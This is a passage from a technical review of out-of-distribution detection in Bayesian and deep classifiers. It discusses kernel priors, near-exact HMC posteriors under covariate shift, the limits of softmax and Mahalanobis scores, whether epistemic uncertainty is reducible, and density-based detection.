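The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network shares some of this behaviour because it depends on the length of the inputs and the angle between them. For a network with one hidden layer, two input features and the prior that D'Angelo and Henning use, the prior variance is 1.5 at the origin and 26.5 at a distance of 10 from it. They fitted Gaussian processes to 20 points from two clusters in a plane. The uncertainty followed the data closely with the RBF kernel but not with the ReLU kernel. Networks with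 cosine activations gave nearly the same result as the RBF kernel, so the problem is specific to certain architectures.

They then trained networks of ordinary width on the same data and sampled their weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of infinitely wide networks. In another test, with training points on two concentric rings, ReLU networks were not clearly uncertain in the empty centre or between the rings. Foong and colleagues had found that ReLU networks with exact inference were much more uncertain between two clusters of training points than at the clusters themselves. Whether a ReLU network is more uncertain away from its training data therefore depends on where those data lie.

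The RBF kernel's advantage disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into five tasks with two digits each and fitted a Gaussian process to 1,000 images per task. The OOD inputs were either the other eight digits or clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Kernel | Accuracy on familiar digits | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
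| RBF, $\ell=1$ | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $\ell=5$ | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $\ell=10$ | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to the distance measure. Some unfamiliar images are closer in pixels to the training images than some test digits are, so no length scale separates the unfamiliar images from the test digits. These results support the claim that exact inference does not guarantee that a model's uncertainty will reveal unfamiliar inputs. They do not show that ReLU networks detect such inputs poorly in practice, since the ReLU kernel did about as well as the best RBF kernels on the images tested.

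A model can also have a high AUROC and still be confident about inputs unlike its training data. D'Angelo and Henning suggest checking whether the inputs with the lowest uncertainty resemble the training data, which requires no OOD dataset. Their model with a ReLU kernel separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. But when they searched flat slices through the space of images, its lowest-uncertainty inputs barely looked like digits, and it was confident about images that were neither digits nor clothing.

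Researchers often use OOD benchmarks to compare methods of approximate inference. This makes sense only if the exact posterior would do well on the same benchmark. Otherwise, a method with a higher AUROC may approximate the posterior less accurately.

### Generalisation against caution

People choose priors mainly to make a model predict well, and D'Angelo and Henning argue that this can conflict with detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They generated noisy data from a sine wave between 0 and 12.5 and fitted them with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a lower squared error on test data (0.014 against 0.029), although the standard deviations were 0.008 and 0.016. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, where the RBF kernel's uncertainty rose.

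A model needs less data to learn a good function when its prior concentrates on the right kind of function, and standard bounds on the prediction error are tighter when the posterior stays close to the prior. But high uncertainty away from the data requires a prior with many functions that fit the data but differ elsewhere.

Whether the periodic model's confidence is a fault depends on what the detector is for. If the function really is periodic, the model's confidence at $x=100$ is justified, and a user who wants warnings about likely mistakes would not want one there. A warning would still be useful to someone who wants to know whether the inputs have changed.

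### Near-exact posteriors on shifted images

Sampling the posterior of a realistic network takes enormous computing power. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors, with the full training set at every step. One sample can require the equivalent of tens of thousands of passes through the data. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, separate runs agreed closely on about 91% of predicted probabilities, but less well on the weights.

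These networks made better predictions on familiar images than ordinarily trained networks or deep ensembles did. The study also reports good OOD detection, which suggests that accurate posteriors can help with this task. But the networks generalised surprisingly badly under covariate shift.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigated why Bayesian networks can be less accurate than ordinary networks on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian ResNet was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network trained to find the most probable weights. On clean images, the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate. With a smaller network trained on MNIST, one version of the Bayesian model fell to chance accuracy on foggy and brightened digits, while a deep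 ensemble stayed above 90%.

Their explanation involves pixels that never vary in the training data, such as the corners of MNIST images, which are always black. Because these pixels are always zero, the training data don't affect the first-layer weights attached to them, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, each posterior sample multiplies them by random weights. Ordinary training avoids this problem because weight decay pulls unused weights to zero.

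Suppose 100 corner pixels rise from 0 to 1 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The input to a hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 across the posterior samples, but it does not change in the ordinary network. The same thing happens with any linear dependency. For example, if two pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference.

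More accurate inference makes this problem worse, and Izmailov and colleagues show why many approximate methods avoid it. But the randomness that harms accuracy should help with detection, because the samples disagree when the corner pixels are bright. This may partly explain why the same kind of network detected unfamiliar inputs well but generalised poorly.

### Priors chosen for unfamiliar inputs

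If the prior determines how a model behaves far from the training data, one can try to choose a better prior. Izmailov and colleagues gave first-layer weights low prior variance in directions along which the training images do not vary, which improved accuracy under covariate shift. But the corner pixels then have little effect on the network's output, so predictions from different posterior samples no longer differ when those pixels light up. The prior that makes the model more robust to this shift should therefore make it worse at detecting the shift.

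Detection would benefit from a prior over functions that behaves like the RBF kernel, but such a prior is difficult to set through the weights. D'Angelo and Henning show two priors over the weights of one network that fit the same data well but give very different uncertainty elsewhere. Several methods can match a network's prior to a chosen Gaussian process. One of them, the ridgelet prior that Takuo Matsubara and colleagues published in 2021, comes with a proof that the match becomes exact in the limit.

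All the methods that D'Angelo and Henning review require the user to specify a set of inputs on which the network should match the target process. In their example, a network with 3,000 hidden units resembles the target process inside the chosen interval, but nothing enforces the resemblance outside it. Covering the space of possible photographs is much harder than covering an interval. They compare the task to training on OOD examples, because both require specifying in advance where the model should be uncertain.

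### Uncertain labels and distant features

Li and colleagues start from the scores rather than the posterior. Neither a classifier's output nor a feature distance is the probability that the input came from another distribution. The output measures how uncertain the label is, given that one of the known classes is correct, while the distance measures how unusual the input's features are in a network that learned only to separate those classes.

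In one simple demonstration, an 18-layer ResNet learned to classify CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones, so its output scores do not reliably show which inputs are unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet's, the output scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures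 as about ordinary ImageNet images.

Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the largest logit, entropy and energy all averaged above 60%. The rates varied widely by model and dataset. With the largest logit as the score, a ResNet-50 accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD images and 54% of texture images as in-distribution. The largest model, a Vision Transformer with broad pretraining, accepted 45% and 34%, respectively.

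The rates were even higher for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, passed as familiar. It is hard to call this a failure, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels as the training data, and a model that handles captions correctly should arguably accept them.

The multi-label result is also limited to scores that mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning measure disagreement between posterior samples to avoid mistaking ambiguous inputs for unfamiliar ones. But disagreement does not show that dogs are unfamiliar if every sampled model has learned features that treat dogs as cats.

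### How much of the error is unavoidable

Li and colleagues trained an oracle to find out how much better a feature-based detector could be. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled features from familiar and OOD inputs. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error. Even for the largest pretrained model, this gap was over 5 percentage points on ImageNet-OOD.

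They also measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection with the Mahalanobis distance. Using both familiar and OOD data, they reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, choosing the number that gave the best detection. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two Vision Transformers in this test, the reduction removed nearly all the error that was not due to overlapping features. But components chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse at finding textures and wildlife photographs, so one cannot know which components to keep without knowing the OOD data.

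The figure for irreducible error is not a strict limit, because the oracle is linear. Suppose a layer has one feature, with cats at −1, dogs at 1 and aeroplanes at 0. Any linear score puts the aeroplanes between the two animals and has an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance to the nearest training example separates the aeroplanes from the animals perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance is quadratic in the features, so a linear oracle may perform worse than it does. Li and colleagues reasonably call the oracle a proxy for the best possible detector, but their experiment does not support their claim that no feature-based method could correct the oracle's remaining errors. A flexible oracle, tested on held-out data, would give a better estimate.

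This objection does not apply to the finding about irrelevant features, which concerns the Mahalanobis distance directly. The finding is also consistent with the earlier results in which the best layer depended on the type of shift.

### Pretraining and outlier examples

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, because a network that has learned to recognise hundreds of animals has features that distinguish a dog from a cat. Across 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs too. But the best models on ImageNet-OOD had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. They had therefore already seen the test classes, which explains some of the largest gains.

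They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class for a set of outlier images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this improved detection of most new classes but not of MNIST digits. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, because the model learned to make uncertain predictions for many inputs it could have classified.

Adding an explicit class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the later OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. A driver-assistance system will encounter objects that nobody thought to include, so a representative extra class may be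 impossible to collect.

### Whether more data removes the warning

Li and colleagues also argue against epistemic uncertainty on the grounds that, with unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a single model and disagreement vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they used features from an ImageNet classifier to fit a last-layer Laplace approximation for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a single classifier with no posterior.

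The premise holds for the two-hypothesis model, but not for every model. Consider $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where both weights have a prior variance of 1 and $x_2$ is always zero in training, like a black corner pixel. If the noise variance is 1 and $x_1^2$ averages 1, then after $n$ observations

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\frac{x_1^2}{1+n}+x_2^2$$

At the familiar input (1, 0), the variance falls from 0.5 after one observation to 0.001 after a thousand, while at the unfamiliar input (0, 3) it stays at 9 however many observations are added. More data therefore improves this detector, because the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs keeps growing. D'Angelo and Henning note more generally that a network accepts inputs far outside the support of the data, where disagreement may remain even after infinitely many observations.

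Even when the uncertainty does shrink everywhere, the ranking of inputs need not change. In a two-class last-layer model, once $n$ is large, the variance of the logit at $x$ is about $v(x)/n$, and mutual information in nats is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{p(1-p)\,v(x)}{2n}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability. Every input's score falls in proportion to $1/n$, so AUROC settles at a fixed value instead of falling to chance. The illustration by Li and colleagues plots the maximum of the averaged probabilities, and that score does approach an ordinary classifier's confidence as the posterior narrows. Repeating the experiment with mutual information would show whether the decline comes from the posterior or the score.

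### Is epistemic uncertainty the reducible kind?

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data can reduce. A posterior that stays wide however much data arrives does not fit this definition, and D'Angelo and Henning asked whether its uncertainty should be called epistemic. Young (2026) went further in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proving that the usual definition contradicts the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information.

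In Young's example, inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training input is 0. A fair coin toss fixes a hidden bit $J$. Labels at 0 are independent coin flips, while the label at 1 equals $J$. The mutual information between the label at 1 and $J$ is one bit, so by the usual measure all the uncertainty about that label is epistemic. A single observation at 1 would remove this uncertainty, but no number of training examples reduces it, so it is not epistemic by the usual definition.

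Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one can collect, and divides uncertainty into three kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if one knows $J$. More data from the training distribution removes the second kind, and only data from elsewhere removes the third. The third kind is the useful one for detection because it remains at unfamiliar inputs after long training. Calibration tests do not detect it, because a model that outputs 50% at input 1 is perfectly calibrated over repeated tosses for $J$.

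Young argues that common practice takes "reducible" to mean reducible by more of the same kind of data. Researchers often validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and active learning systems respond to high values by collecting more examples of the same kind. One could object that the word always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily more of the same, but Young replies that this concedes the point. Others had already criticised the definition, as Young acknowledges, but the formal contradiction is new.

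Young also argues that ensemble disagreement does not estimate mutual information. In a noisy version of the example, the true mutual information was 0.53 bits, but disagreement between eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because they all learned the same hedged answer. This result applies to networks trained across many problems with different values of $J$, for which the hedged answer is the best one. An ordinary deep ensemble learns from one dataset and has no such examples at input 1.

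For that case, Young analyses linear regression with more weights than examples. If $Px$ is the part of an input perpendicular to every training input, the ensemble's variance is $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights. The exact posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $\tau$ is the prior standard deviation of the weights. The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of $\alpha^2/\tau^2$, which can take any positive value because $\alpha$ is a training setting. This makes the variance useless as a measure of how much uncertainty there is. But the factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the true posterior does and detects unfamiliar ones as well as exact inference would.

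### Adding a density

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, propose treating unfamiliarity as a separate kind of uncertainty, which they call domain uncertainty and represent by the density $p(x\mid\mathcal D)$. Part of their case is that the mutual information of an ensemble with $M$ equally weighted members cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, or 2.32 bits for five members, so inputs that differ greatly in unfamiliarity could receive similar scores. However, the limit matters only if many inputs score close to it, and it does not by itself make the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

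In a more direct experiment, they tested a five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images. The SVHN images did not have systematically higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images, and rejecting inputs by mutual information worked less well than rejecting them by aleatoric uncertainty or maximum probability. This contrasts with the high AUROCs that Hofman and colleagues measured for mutual information on the same pair of datasets. Disagreement among ensemble members seems to depend heavily on how the ensemble was trained.

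Multiplying the predicted probability by the true input density improved rejection substantially, but no real system has access to that density. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that learning it is very hard for images and text. Li and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect density model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

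The density of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between OOD and familiar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian and OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. Flagging inputs with low density under the correct model gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model whose mean is far to the left fits the familiar data poorly, but its density falls as inputs move right, so its AUROC is 0.92. If the OOD inputs instead had mean −2, the correct model would still score 0.86 and the bad one would score 0.08. The bad model does better only when its error happens to suit the OOD data, so the example is weak evidence against using density as a default when nothing is known about the OOD data.

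Experiments on real models also show that a better fit to familiar data can make detection of unfamiliar inputs worse. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in an ImageNet ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images steadily worsened while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Among normalising flows of different sizes trained on celebrity portraits, those with the worst likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond some point further improvements in likelihood lowered AUROC. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with its training loss as the score, detected wildlife photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it often reconstructed accurately despite never having trained on them.

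A density model can also accurately capture distinctions that do not matter to its user. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with a thousand breeds of dog and ten of cat. If half the images show dogs, half show cats, and the breeds of each animal are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model of breeds makes every dog look more unfamiliar than any cat. A user who wants to detect other animals would need a density over species instead. The choice depends on what the user counts as out-of-distribution, which the training images do not determine.
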